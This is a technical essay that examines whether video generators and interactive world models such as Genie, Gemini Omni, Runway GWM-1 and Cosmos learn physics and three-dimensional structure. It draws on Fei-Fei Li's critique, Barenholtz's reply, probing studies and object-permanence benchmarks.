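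Matching the distribution is also a stricter standard than convincing a viewer. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, define how real a set of images looks by how often the best possible judge could tell them from real ones:

p_success = ½ + ½ d_TV

The distance d_TV is 0 when generated and real images have the same distribution and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. At 0, even the ideal judge can only guess. The ideal judge would notice a shadow that was a fraction of a degree off, while most people would not. ByteDance ran a human version of the test, asking evaluators to tell Seedance 2.0's output from real clips, and used the results to tune the model's aesthetics. Human judges can end up guessing while d_TV is still large. A model that learns only from their verdicts then gets no further correction, whereas flow matching on real footage still penalises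 the wrong shadow.

So the objective of the main training stage does not limit a generator to video that is merely plausible. In practice, several things keep the generator from reaching a perfect fit.

#### Finite data

For any finite training set, the exact minimum of the flow-matching loss can be written as a formula, and a generator that reached it would only reproduce its training clips. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (2025) compared this ideal generator with a 34-million-parameter network trained on different numbers of small photographs. The network produced new images when it failed to match the ideal.

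The same reasoning applies to video generators, though they are far larger. They produce new clips only because the network departs from the exact solution, and the loss doesn't determine how. The network might fill the gaps between training clips with something like a physical law, or it might imitate the nearest clip. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models imitated training examples when they had to go beyond their training data.

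#### Limited context

Kandinsky's joint training on video and sound used clips of at most five seconds, so the loss in that training never depended on how a video's first second relates to its tenth. Few five-second clips can show a flight over a city followed by a drive through the same streets. A generator could fit such clips perfectly without learning to keep a building the same after the last frame showing it has dropped out of the input.

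Footage also records only what people chose to do. People tend to push a full mug harder than an empty one, so in ordinary video both may slide roughly the same distance. A generator that learned this pattern would match the footage but mispredict what happens when a robot pushes every mug with the same force. Longer clips wouldn't fix the problem, but recordings of the forces would.

#### Compression

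Each latent cell represents 768 colour values with 16 numbers. With the camera from the car example, a beam 10 centimetres thick at 20 metres spans 5 pixels, less than the width of one cell. The 16 numbers can still encode the beam's edges, but only roughly, and the decoder has learned to fill in the rest with detail that looks real. This hardly matters for a film, but an engineer who measured the beam from the frames would get a number that depended partly on what the decoder filled in.

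#### Tuning to human preference

Li's description fits the later stages of training best. Kandinsky Lab fine-tuned the model's picture generation on 4,663 scenes, only 147 of them in the architecture category. Technical screeners and cinematography experts had chosen the scenes with an emphasis on aesthetics and camerawork. The lab stopped fine-tuning when the results looked best. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated ten clips for each prompt and learned to favour those with higher scores. Two of the eight scoring terms rated the picture, using models of human preference, three rated the sound, and three rated how well the sound matched the picture. None checked geometry or measured motion against a physical law.

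The sampling method moves clips further from the learned distribution. Kandinsky Lab removed the prompt from a tenth of the training examples, so the transformer learned to predict with and without one. During generation, the full model exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This makes clips follow their prompts more closely, but they are no longer fair samples from p(o₁…o_N | c), even if the transformer has learned that distribution perfectly.

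Li warns in the World Labs essay that optimising for beauty can sacrifice the precision a robot needs. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* offers more mixed evidence. Judges found that clips made after reinforcement learning looked better and had more realistic motion than clips made before it, and the question they answered mentioned the rules of the physical world. Preference tuning can evidently remove physical errors that people notice. But it doesn't train a model to correct the ones they miss, and the judges' votes can't show whether it makes those worse.

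### One particular building

Even without any of these faults, a generator would be the wrong source for the dimensions of a real house. If an architect extending a five-storey house typed a description of it into a perfect generator, the result would be a house that could exist, but its dimensions might not match those of the real one. In Blau and Michaeli's extreme case, random real photographs look perfectly natural even if they are unrelated to the picture someone is trying to restore.

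Suppose houses fitting the description average 16 metres in height, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. An architect who always guessed 16 metres would have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.5 metres. One who measured the generated house would have a typical error of 2.1 metres, because the generated house and the real one both vary around the average. A random draw from the possibilities always has twice the mean squared error of the best guess. But a street generated from the best guess would look unconvincing, because every house would be exactly 16 metres tall. Blau and Michaeli prove that this kind of conflict between accuracy and realism arises for any measure of error whenever the input doesn't fully determine the answer.

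Photographs of the house would reduce the error, and they would also soften the conflict. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that a method can often beat random draws on accuracy and look just as natural. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates the formula for the best trade-off:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D is the mean squared error, and P measures how far the guesses are from looking natural, where 0 is perfect. D* is the smallest possible error, and P* is the value of P for the most accurate guesses. If heights follow a bell curve and the photographs explain half of the variance, a random draw has an error of twice D*, while the best natural-looking method has an error only 17% above D*. No method can get below D* without more information about the house, such as a survey.

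A simulator that generates a mesh from the same description faces the same limit, because the heights of its walls would be guesses too.

The architect needs one house, so other plausible houses are of no use. But a robot learning to climb stairs could benefit from a thousand different staircases, even if none matches a real one, as long as each behaves like a real staircase.

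## What developers claim for video models, and how they answered

Google DeepMind's product page for Genie 4, an interactive video generator the company previewed in October 2026, offers "an infinite playground for robotics simulations". Li had classed the previous version, Genie 3, as a renderer and warned against trusting renderers to train robots. Neither Google DeepMind nor Runway, a video company that also builds world models, appears to have replied publicly to her essay. They make their case for video models in announcements and interviews, many of which predate the essay.

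### Looking physical, learning physics and replacing a simulator

Developers often treat three claims as one: that a model's videos look more physical than before, that the model has learned physics, and that it can replace a simulator. But a clip can look physical even when the motion in it is wrong. A ball dropped from two metres lands after 0.64 seconds. If the ball in a generated clip takes 0.7 seconds, it falls as if gravity were 17% weaker, but few viewers would notice.

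To show that the model has learned physics, its developer would need it to give correct times for drops that rarely appear in training footage, such as one on the Moon, where the ball takes about 1.6 seconds to fall. An engineer who wanted to use the model in place of a simulator would also need to be able to set the ball's mass and bounce, repeat the drop thousands of times and read off where the ball lands.

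The word "simulator" adds to the confusion. OpenAI called Sora a world simulator when it appeared in 2024, as DeepTech深科技 recalled when it introduced Li's essay. Sora is a renderer in Li's scheme because its output was video. Developers tend to use "simulate" more loosely, to mean generating what a camera would record if something happened. In that sense, a video generator can simulate a falling ball without outputting the ball's position.

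The term "world model" is also used more loosely now. In July 2026, TMTPost, which ran the "painted skin" headline, published a contributor's commentary, *人人都在喊的世界模型*, whose title calls the term AI's biggest "concept basket". The writer complained that even teams building video generators had renamed their latest models "world models", reasoning that anything able to generate video can model the world.

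### Google DeepMind's case for worlds without stored geometry

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that generates a world at 24 frames per second while a user moves through it. It compares the model with Gaussian splatting and neural radiance fields (networks that store the colour and density of a scene at every point). Both methods let people explore a consistent scene but depend on an explicit three-dimensional representation. Genie 3 has no such representation, yet its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. In one example, a user explores Greek ruins, and the trees beside a building look the same each time they come back into view.

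Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency emergent, and they present the lack of stored geometry as an advantage. A splat scene typically records how a place looked at one moment, so somebody has to add rules before a river can flow or a door can open. Genie 3 generates each frame from the description of the world and the user's actions. A typed instruction can change the weather or add a character.

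Li describes a shortage of data for simulators, which is another point in favour of video models. Footage is plentiful and records motion as well as shape, so a bigger and better video model should pick up facts about the world that nobody has written into a simulator. The trees are modest evidence for this, because nobody gave the model coordinates for them.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that generating a world frame by frame is generally harder than generating a whole video, because inaccuracies accumulate. If each new frame puts a wall a tenth of a pixel too far to the left, the wall is 144 pixels out of place after a minute, or 1,440 frames. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel and leave it about 4 pixels off. A program that draws a mesh uses the same stored coordinates for every frame, so its errors don't build up like this. Genie 3 can limit this drift by referring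 back to earlier frames, but its visual memory goes back only about a minute.

The announcement also blurs two kinds of consistency. It says generated worlds have to stay "physically consistent" and cites the trees as evidence. But the trees demonstrate persistence, which means keeping objects and their changes consistent while they are out of view. A world with perfect persistence could still get physics wrong, for example by making balls fall too slowly.

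Parker-Holder and Fruchter do say elsewhere in the announcement that their company's video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3 have "a deep understanding of intuitive physics", but they report no test of it. In *Genie 3*, the abstract of a conference talk, Ball and Spencer similarly say that Genie 3 can model complex physical properties such as water and lighting.

### Gemini Omni

In May 2026, the month before Li's essay, Google launched a newer video model, Gemini Omni. According to Google, a later version makes ten-second clips and replaces Veo 3.1 in the Gemini app. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* reports that Google credited Omni with a better intuitive understanding of gravity, kinetic energy and fluids, and said this lets the model generate scenes with more accurate physics. Google thus combined a claim about what the model has learned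 with a claim about its output, and presented the first as the cause of the second.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further, telling reporters that world models were taking AI "from predicting text to simulating reality", according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. He called Gemini Omni the next step in that direction.

Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind came closest to contradicting Li in advance. A few weeks before she complained that renderers optimise for looking real, he said that Omni "doesn't just build scenes that look real, it reasons about what should happen next", in remarks quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Google Unveils Gemini Omni, An AI Model That Can Create Videos*. But he went on to describe the benefit as a move from photorealism to "meaningful storytelling", which requires much less of a model than engineering does.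 A film-maker only needs a glass to break when it hits the floor, but a packaging engineer needs to know the height from which it breaks.

### Genie 4

Li's essay did not change how Google DeepMind describes its interactive models. Almost five months later, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presented Genie 3's successor as "a new generation of world simulation" with "advanced physics".

The product page makes more careful claims in places. According to the page, objects collide and water flows in Genie 4's worlds, and users can direct "plausible cause-and-effect sequences". Li says renderers are good at plausibility. One prompt under that heading describes a robot arm that drips liquid into a lab plate and triggers tiny electric sparks. Liquid doesn't normally do this in a real lab, so the example shows that Genie 4 can draw a requested effect, but not whether it can predict which effect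 would really follow. Another prompt, for exactly two axolotls, ends with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!", presumably because the writer had seen a model add legs.

Google DeepMind also explains Genie 4's consistency differently from Genie 3's. It says that Gemini models provide reasoning needed to help keep the simulation coherent, which suggests that frame-by-frame generation alone was not enough. The company doesn't explain what those models pass to the generator. If they keep a written list of what the scene contains, Genie 4 already has a simple explicit record of its world, though in words rather than geometry.

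The limits that Google DeepMind concedes have changed little in nearly fifteen months.

| Limit | Genie 3, August 2025 | Genie 4, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a session | a few minutes | a few minutes |
| Consistency | good for several minutes, with about a minute of visual memory | details and objects can drift, especially in long sessions or after several complex edits |
| Several independent agents | hard to model accurately | hard to model accurately |
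| Real places | not geographically exact | not exact |
| Legible text | often only if the prompt includes it | often only if the prompt includes it |
| Actions open to an agent | a restricted range | not listed |
| Sound | not listed | accuracy needs more work |
| Errors of physics | not listed | not listed |

The missing entry on physics matters most for the robot playground, because a robot could learn from errors that no viewer would notice. The drift matters too, because if a cup changed shape while the robot looked away, the robot would learn something false about cups.

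Google DeepMind has tried both models with AI agents, and the older experiment was more informative. Parker-Holder and Fruchter's team gave goals to SIMA, an agent for 3D virtual worlds. SIMA sent navigation commands to Genie 3, which generated the results without access to the goal, so SIMA could fail.

In the Genie 4 experiment, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it draws the scene. Given a caption about a robot picking up a cup, Genie 4 may draw a successful grasp even if a real gripper would drop the cup. A simulator can check a plan only if the plan can fail in it, and Google DeepMind mentions no failed plans and no comparison with a real robot in its description. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Genie 4 can illustrate robot tasks, but not that it can replace a simulator.

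### Runway

Runway became known for selling video tools to film-makers, but its founders have also wanted to simulate the world beyond film. In July 2025, co-founder Anastasis Germanidis asked Fortune (2025) to imagine models so good at depicting reality that they could simulate most of what people care about. The magazine reported that he meant biology, robotics and physics as well as stories. Cristóbal Valenzuela, the chief executive, said AI laboratories had been obsessed with simulating the human mind and that this might be the wrong approach in the long run. He wanted to simulate "pretty much every instruction you have in the physical world". Both men were describing a future in which generated video might serve as a simulator, and neither said that Runway's models could do this yet.

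Runway announced its first world model, GWM-1, in December 2025. Axon (2025) reported in *Runway claims its GWM-1 “world models” can stay coherent for minutes* that the name covers three models, each built on Runway's text-to-video model Gen-4.5. They generate video step by step, as Genie does. Much of what GWM-1 has learned about physics may therefore come from the same footage from which Gen-4.5 learned how things look.

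Runway claims more for GWM-1 than visual quality. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, says that Runway trained the models to understand how scenes behave as well as how they look, and that the scenes stay consistent wherever the camera points. As with Genie 3, this consistency is evidence of persistence, but it doesn't establish that the models have learned how objects respond to force.

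In a May 2026 profile, *Runway started by helping filmmakers*, Germanidis said that training models directly on observational data from the world was AI's next frontier. His company is betting that such models can learn how the world works, whereas language models learn how people describe it. Li would agree with much of this. Her essay opens under the heading "The World Is Not Made of Words", and she too wants models that learn from space and time. But she wants the model to produce a readable description of the world, while GWM-1 produces video.

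### ByteDance and NVIDIA

ByteDance's evaluators compared Seedance 2.0's clips with real ones, a test that can support only a claim about appearance. A clip of the ball that lands 0.06 seconds late would probably pass, so a good score is not evidence that Seedance could replace a simulator.

NVIDIA makes the broadest claim. Nine days after Fei-Fei Li's essay, Tsinghua University hosted an online talk whose abstract, *Cosmos 3* (Max Li, 2026), describes a family of models that take in and generate language, images, video, sound and robot actions within one architecture. According to the abstract, the family effectively includes video generators, world simulators, models that output actions and models that interpret images.

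Some of these claims have good support. Max Li reports that the firm Artificial Analysis ranked further-trained versions of Cosmos 3 as the best open-source models for making images from text and video from images. Another version ranked first on RoboArena, which compares programs that control robots. These results cover rendering and planning, but the abstract gives no ranking for simulation and mentions no limitations.

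Cosmos 3 may not be a simulator by Fei-Fei Li's definition. The outputs listed in the abstract do not include geometry or any other direct reading of the world's state. The model might give the position of a mug if a user asked it to describe a scene in words, but a physics engine would need far more exact data. If Cosmos 3 could already do everything a conventional simulator does, NVIDIA would find its own simulation platform, Omniverse, harder to sell.

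### Other founders and the press

Reporters described world models more modestly than their makers did. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (July 2026) says that such models aim to simulate the physical world, "or at least a useful approximation of it". This narrower claim is easier to defend than Pichai's "simulating reality", because the accuracy needed depends on the job. A model that makes the ball fall 17% too gently is still useful for a cartoon, though it would be dangerous to rely on it for a crash test.

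The Associated Press's June article quoted several people with their own reasons for building world models, though none of them answered Li directly. Louis Castricato studied language models for more than seven years before leaving his doctorate at Brown University to found Overworld, which makes game worlds that adapt as a character moves through them. He boasted that players can simply walk through doors, and said, "We optimize for interaction above anything else." Li's contrast between visual plausibility and physical accuracy leaves out this goal. A game door has to open when the player pushes it, but it can swing at the wrong speed and look a little rough without spoiling the game.

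Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, said that "world model" was quickly becoming a buzzword. He uses the term for something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. This definition excludes a generator that turns a prompt into a finished clip, unless the prompt can somehow include an agent's actions. It doesn't exclude Genie or GWM-1, and it doesn't require explicit geometry.

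Martial Hebert, a roboticist and dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, sounded closer to Li. He said that picking up a coffee mug involves the geometry of the world, the movement of the hand and physical contact with the cup. Contact is especially hard to learn from footage, because the hand hides the surfaces it touches and the video doesn't record how hard it squeezes. Hebert still thought world models would be most useful as a faster and cheaper way to develop capable robots.

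Steve Jang of the venture firm Kindred Ventures, an investor in Overworld, disagreed with the prediction that Li and NVIDIA share. He expects many types of model with different designs, and doubts there will be "one large, dense model to rule them all". His investments fit that view. They include Causal Labs, which builds models to predict the weather, a task for which generating cinematic video or robot actions is of little use.

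## Whether a video generator holds a three-dimensional scene

Li writes that video generators have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure, while Google DeepMind reports that the trees in Genie 3 stay the same without any stored geometry. Both can be true because "spatial understanding" has at least four meanings.

| Meaning | What it amounts to in the kitchen | How to test for it |
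|---|---|---|
| Explicit geometry | a mesh or list of coordinates that gives a program the mug's position | inspect what the model stores and outputs |
| Implicit geometry | activity inside the network from which someone can work out how far away the mug is | train a small network to read that activity |
| Persistence | a mug that has slid to a stop by the time the camera turns away and comes back | turn the camera away and back |
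| Continuation of a learned sequence | frames of the kind that usually follow such frames in real footage | compare the clips with footage |

A model can have some of these without the others. It could put the mug back in the right place by copying an earlier frame, without representing the mug's distance. Or it could represent the distance of everything in view but lose that information once the camera turns.

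Li directly denies only that video generators have explicit geometry, although her drone shot example also implies that they have trouble with persistence. TMTPost rejects all four senses of holding a scene. Its "painted skin" headline implies a surface with nothing behind it, and its summary denies that renderers understand three-dimensional structure in any sense, even the modest one in which continuing a sequence well enough is a kind of understanding.

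### Geometry inside the network

Implicit geometry can be measured directly. Huang, Xiang Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, fed real videos to four open generators and measured how well a small network could reconstruct the filmed scene from the generators' internal activity. The four were CogVideoX, Open-Sora 2.0, the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, and Aether, a version of CogVideoX trained further with three-dimensional objectives.

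For comparison, the team ran the same test on three networks that don't generate video. V-JEPA, the predecessor of the V-JEPA 2 network that Shen and colleagues used, encodes whole clips. DINOv2 encodes each frame separately, so it cannot combine views. Fast3R served as the specialist baseline because it was trained on three-dimensional data to predict the position of every visible point from several images.

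The procedure had three steps:

1. The researchers added some noise to a compressed clip, ran the generator for one denoising step with an empty prompt, and recorded the activity of one layer. The generator's weights stayed fixed throughout.
2. They took the recordings for four frames, the first one and three others at least five frames apart, and fed them to a probe. This was a transformer with only four blocks.
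3. They trained the probe to output the depth of each pixel, the position and direction of the camera, and a point map, which gives the three-dimensional position of everything visible.

The point map is the most demanding output because it places the points from all four frames in the first frame's coordinate system. A network that estimated depth well in each frame but couldn't relate the frames to one another would do badly on it.

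The probe was trained and tested on two video datasets. CO3Dv2 contains clips in which the camera circles a single object, and DL3DV contains clips of large, cluttered scenes. In the results below, lower errors and higher camera scores are better.

| Network | Objects: point error | Objects: depth error | Objects: camera score | Scenes: point error | Scenes: depth error | Scenes: camera score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
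| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Aether | 0.501 | 0.249 | 0.571 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

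Wan was a close second to Fast3R on objects. On scenes it beat Fast3R on every measure, with a point error 24% lower and a depth error 37% lower. The scenes were the fairer comparison, because Fast3R's training had included the object dataset, CO3Dv2, but not the scene dataset, DL3DV. Wan was trained on ordinary video, without three-dimensional data.

The camera score measures the precision of these reconstructions. For each pair of frames, the researchers took the larger of the errors in the camera's rotation and direction of travel. A pair that is off by e degrees adds 1 − e/30 to the score, and a pair off by more than 30 degrees adds nothing. Wan scored 0.660 on scenes, equivalent to an error of about 10 degrees on every pair. On a stricter version with a 5-degree cutoff, Wan scored 0.136 and Fast3R 0.134. The generator therefore did well against a specialist, but this small probe did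 not produce a precise reconstruction of the scene from either network.

Huang and colleagues estimated the "true" geometry with VGGT, a large reconstruction network, which they gave every frame of the clip instead of four. The probe copies VGGT's basic design on a smaller scale, so an error that VGGT makes consistently would count as correct. This probably matters little for the ranking, since every network was scored against the same reference. The researchers also rescaled each scene before scoring, so the results don't show whether a generator can distinguish a full-size car from a toy one.

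Other results help explain where the geometry comes from. DINOv2 was competitive on depth but far behind on point maps, which suggests that combining information over time matters more than reading single pictures well. Extra training in three dimensions had mixed effects. Aether beat CogVideoX on scenes but had larger errors on objects, perhaps because it had learned mainly from synthetic scenes. Size also had mixed effects. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters cut Wan's point error by 23%, but CogVideoX got 2% worse going from 2 to 5 billion. Huang and colleagues suspect that the larger Wan gained from additional training data, but they couldn't separate the effects of size and data because they used models released by others.

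The geometry in Wan's features was also useful for training VGGT, which normally starts from DINO features. The team trained two copies of VGGT on the two collections, one with DINO features and one with Wan's frozen features. The Wan version had a point error of 1.034 on scenes, compared with 2.751 for the DINO version, and it usually did better even with less than a tenth of the training data. Both copies were trained on far less three-dimensional data than the published VGGT, so the advantage might shrink at full scale.

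### What a probe leaves open

The probe shows that a simple network can recover geometry from Wan's activity, but Wan may not use that geometry to generate frames. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) makes the general point that a probe measures what a fixed read-out can decode, not what the model uses.

One difficulty is that the clip already contains the geometry. Wan computes its activity from the video, and Fast3R can reconstruct a scene from the pictures alone. The generator makes this information easier to read. Wan beat the DINOv2 baseline on this, even when Huang and colleagues halved the probe's width. A tougher baseline, which the team didn't test, would apply an equally flexible probe to the generator's current guess at the finished clip. If that did just as well, the inner layers would have added nothing beyond what was in that guess.

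The clips were also real footage. A real street is already consistent, so Wan only has to detect that consistency when it denoises a clip of one. When it starts from pure noise, it has to create a consistent street, and good scores on real clips don't guarantee that it can.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its internal activity and see how the output changes. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small version of Wan. Probes trained to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones worked best late in the network, around block 22 of 30. But when the team added noise to one block at a time during generation, the noise did the most damage early in the network, around blocks 3 to 5. The blocks where the probes worked best are therefore not the ones that most affect the output, although the team also used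 a probe to measure the damage.

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a more striking example from V-JEPA 2, which isn't a video generator. Its encoder turns video into features, and its predictor fills in features for regions missing from its input. In one test, a box closes over a ball, and for the next 3.5 seconds a probe detected from the encoder's features whether the ball was inside, with a score between 0.91 and 1.00. After half a second, the same probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs, so the predictor was dropping information that the encoder's features still contained.

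The equivalent experiment for geometry would be to find the activity that encodes a wall's distance, change it, and see whether the wall moves farther away in all later frames, with the right perspective. In the toy world of Brodjian and colleagues, similar edits to a disc's position mostly failed until the camera began to move. Huang and colleagues didn't try any such edits.

### Barenholtz's reply to Li

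Two days after Li's essay appeared, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz replied in a short note. He called her taxonomy useful, then asked, "what if we don't need a model of the world at all?" Barenholtz argues that language is an autonomous system that generates its own continuations instead of describing an outside world, and he extends this idea to video.

Barenholtz argues that the physical world constrains what cameras and eyes record, so footage is full of physical regularities. A generator learns to continue sequences with those regularities. In its clips, objects fall, collide and pass behind one another, and bodies move convincingly, although the model contains no gravity constant, skeleton or procedure for calculating collisions. If some of the steps it generates are actions, and their consequences become the next input, continuation starts to resemble an agent moving through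 a world. He concludes that AI may not need world models, and that perhaps people don't either. He had made a longer case in February, in an essay whose subtitle calls the internal map an illusion.

Barenholtz accepts the facts Li states, including that generators lack explicit structure. Li sees this as a defect, but he sees it as a discovery because the clips are good anyway.

Barenholtz also goes further than Li, saying that generative models contain nothing like "a simulator or an inner scene". The probe results count against this claim, at least in its strong form. A four-block probe network can turn Wan's activity into a map that places points from several frames in one coordinate system, which is quite a lot like an inner scene. For large scenes, this map is better than the one the probe produces from a network trained for that task. Barenholtz could answer that the probe assembled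 the scene, having learned from three-dimensional examples, and that Wan only preserved the visual cues to geometry in video. But the same probe, trained on the same examples, did much worse with DINOv2, which suggests that Wan at least organizes those cues by where things are.

The contrast between continuing a sequence and modelling a scene also has a problem. Suppose the camera from the earlier example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, films a parked car 20 metres away in front of a wall 40 metres away. When the camera slides 1 metre to the side, the car shifts by 50 pixels and the wall by 25. If the slide continues, a network can predict the next frames by repeating those shifts, without modelling depth.

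Now suppose that the camera stops sliding and moves 4 metres forward. The distance of a point at depth Z from the centre of the image is multiplied by Z/(Z − 4). A point on the car that was 100 pixels from the centre ends up at 125, and a point on the wall that was also at 100 ends up at 111. Repeating the old shifts gives the wrong answer for both. A network that gets both right has used the wall being twice as far away as the car, in whatever form it encodes this, so even if its output is called a continuation, it depends on the layout of the scene.

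So good continuation and implicit geometry are compatible. The more varied the camera movements a generator handles correctly, the harder it is to explain its success without something equivalent to depth. The remaining dispute is whether the network computes depth once and reuses it for every view, or computes it again for each new frame from the earlier frames it can still access. Probes on a few frames of real footage can't settle this, so a better test is to take the scene out of view.

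### Turning the camera away

Barenholtz's claim that continuation is sufficient depends on the training footage. People rarely film something in progress, turn away and turn back, so the footage contains little evidence of what happens off screen.

In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this situation. In one case, the first frame shows a cat on a bedroom floor and the prompt says that the cat jumps onto the bed. The camera turns away and later returns, when the cat ought to be on the bed. In the generated video, it might still be on the floor, or have vanished, or have split in two. Sometimes the cat moves with the camera and never leaves the picture.

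The benchmark has 25 families of scenes, each in four versions that vary whether the object moves elsewhere and whether it changes in place, for example by folding or tipping over. The researchers collected 9,600 clips from 23 models, not including Google's Genie models. They directed the camera differently depending on the model. Some models took a reference video, some kept a three-dimensional record of the scene, some had built-in camera controls, and seven accepted only written instructions.

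Lu and colleagues scored the stages separately, because a clip can fail for unrelated reasons. They checked whether the camera moved as requested, whether the image stayed coherent, and whether the event looked right while it was in view. Then one AI model decided whether the object had left view and come back in recognisable form, and 2,073 clips, or 22%, passed this check. For those, a second AI model answered yes-or-no questions about the object's position and state. The score is the average probability that this model gave to the right answers, so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean that 62% of the clips were correct, and uninformed guessing would score around 0.5.

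| Model | How it receives the camera movement | Clips with a usable return | State in view | State on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | three-dimensional record | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World 14B | reference video | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| HyDRA | reference video | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1-14B | built-in control | 18.2% | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1-1.3B | built-in control | 13.8% | 0.513 | 0.657 |
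| Hailuo 2.3 | written request | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |
| Kling 2.6 | written request | 3.3% | 0.674 | 0.617 |

Models prompted only with text, including well-known commercial ones, produced some of the best-looking events but tended to keep the subject on screen. This gave viewers few chances to spot errors when the subject returned, so the models' scores on return are based on a small number of clips.

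A fuller record of the scene helped models bring the object back more often, but it did much less to improve the accuracy of the returned object's state. Gen3C, which derives a three-dimensional record from a source video, brought the object back four times as often as Wan-Fun 2.1-14B but scored about the same on the object's state. Gen3C scored 0.711 when the object had moved and only 0.559 when it had changed in place. Lu and colleagues reason that a record of where surfaces were can't supply a change that nobody recorded. They summarize the result as models resuming an object in the state it was in when the camera left it.

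The two Wan-Fun rows allow a rough comparison with the probe study, since both models are camera-controlled versions of Wan 2.1. In the probe study, the larger Wan had clearly better implicit geometry, but the larger Wan-Fun scored slightly lower on return than the smaller one, 0.621 against 0.657. The difference is modest and comes from fewer than a fifth of each model's clips, so it doesn't show that larger models do worse. But there is no sign here that better geometry comes with better persistence.

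The scores support the paper's title less than they appear to. For 14 of the 23 models, the object's state scored higher after the object came back into view than while it was first in view. The two averages cover different clips, because only clips with a usable return count towards the later score. Still, the pattern suggests that many models had trouble generating the event at all, and a wrong state afterwards isn't a failure of memory if the event, such as the cat's jump, never happened in the clip.

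The automatic judge is fairly reliable for comparing clips. People and the judge both assessed 136 pairs for the state of the returned object, and the judge picked the opposite winner in eight. This is stronger evidence for the ranking of clips than for any particular score as a measure of how often a model is right.

### Returning more than once

A newer test, *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), addresses some of these problems. It covers nine models that generate long videos under camera control. In 200 cases, the scene should stay the same while the camera leaves and comes back up to three times. The researchers compare each return with the opening of the clip, so they can detect small changes that accumulate. In another 60 cases, an event is under way when the camera turns away. An AI judge first checks whether the event visibly started before that point, and gives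 the clip zero if it didn't. It then answers eight questions about what happened next.

HY-WorldPlay came first on all seven measures of static memory, which cover people, objects and surroundings, but it was among the worst at letting things change, scoring 0.294 out of 1 for events. LingBot-World scored 0.808 for events but was mediocre at preserving faces and objects. Zhou and colleagues note the same pattern in two earlier benchmarks, where spatially consistent models tended to keep their scenes still.

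HY-WorldPlay, however, scored low mainly because it started only 31.7% of the events, and every event that didn't start counted as zero. Dividing 0.294 by 0.317 gives about 0.93 for the events it did start, so it usually carried an event through once it had begun. This is a different fault from the forgetting that Lu and colleagues describe, and fixing it would require work on starting events.

LingBot-World's final state matched the expected one 75% of the time, which is much better than "no persistent state" would suggest. This result also needs some caution, because the model followed the camera instructions loosely, and some of its success with events may come from the camera never fully turning away from them. Its rotation errors added up to 64% of the prescribed turning. In the test by Lu and colleagues, two versions of LingBot produced a usable return in only about 6% of clips.

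Static memory generally got worse with repeated visits. Between the first return and the third, the nine-model average score fell by 0.217 for recognising a person's face and by 0.205 for an object's shape, partly because the camera drifted further off course each time. But scores for the surroundings also fell, by 0.135 to 0.152 depending on the measure, in clips where the camera had left and returned properly. All nine models build each new stretch of video on the previous one, so a mistake on the first return becomes part of what the model copies on the next. Li's imagined drive through the city would be at least as hard as these trajectories.

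One experiment suggests how the static memory works. Zhou and colleagues ran the second version of LingBot-World with access to three kinds of earlier material: the complete history, recent material only, or recent material plus older views in the direction the camera now faces. With recent material only, the score for objects' appearance fell from 0.564 to 0.426, while scores for events barely fell. Adding the relevant older views raised the appearance score to 0.531, and the model ran about a fifth faster than with the complete history.

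The model seems to rely more on stored views than on a map of the scene. It keeps a room the same largely by looking up how the room appeared earlier. It still has to work out how an old view would look from a new angle, which probably involves implicit geometry. Stored views can't show what happened while the camera was pointing elsewhere, so the model has to simulate those events without them.

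The evidence on hidden objects suggests that training can change this, which lends Barenholtz some support. Xie and Alanwar tested an early NVIDIA Cosmos model that works purely by predicting the next piece of a video. It kept track of a stationary hidden ball for over two seconds, so continuation alone can produce some persistence, but it lost the ball when a moving box carried it. V-JEPA 2's predictor also failed when a box carried the object, until 3,000 steps of training on artificial scenes with boxes raised its score from 0.05 to 1.00. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released 1.5 million training examples for video generators and a 300-question test in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*.

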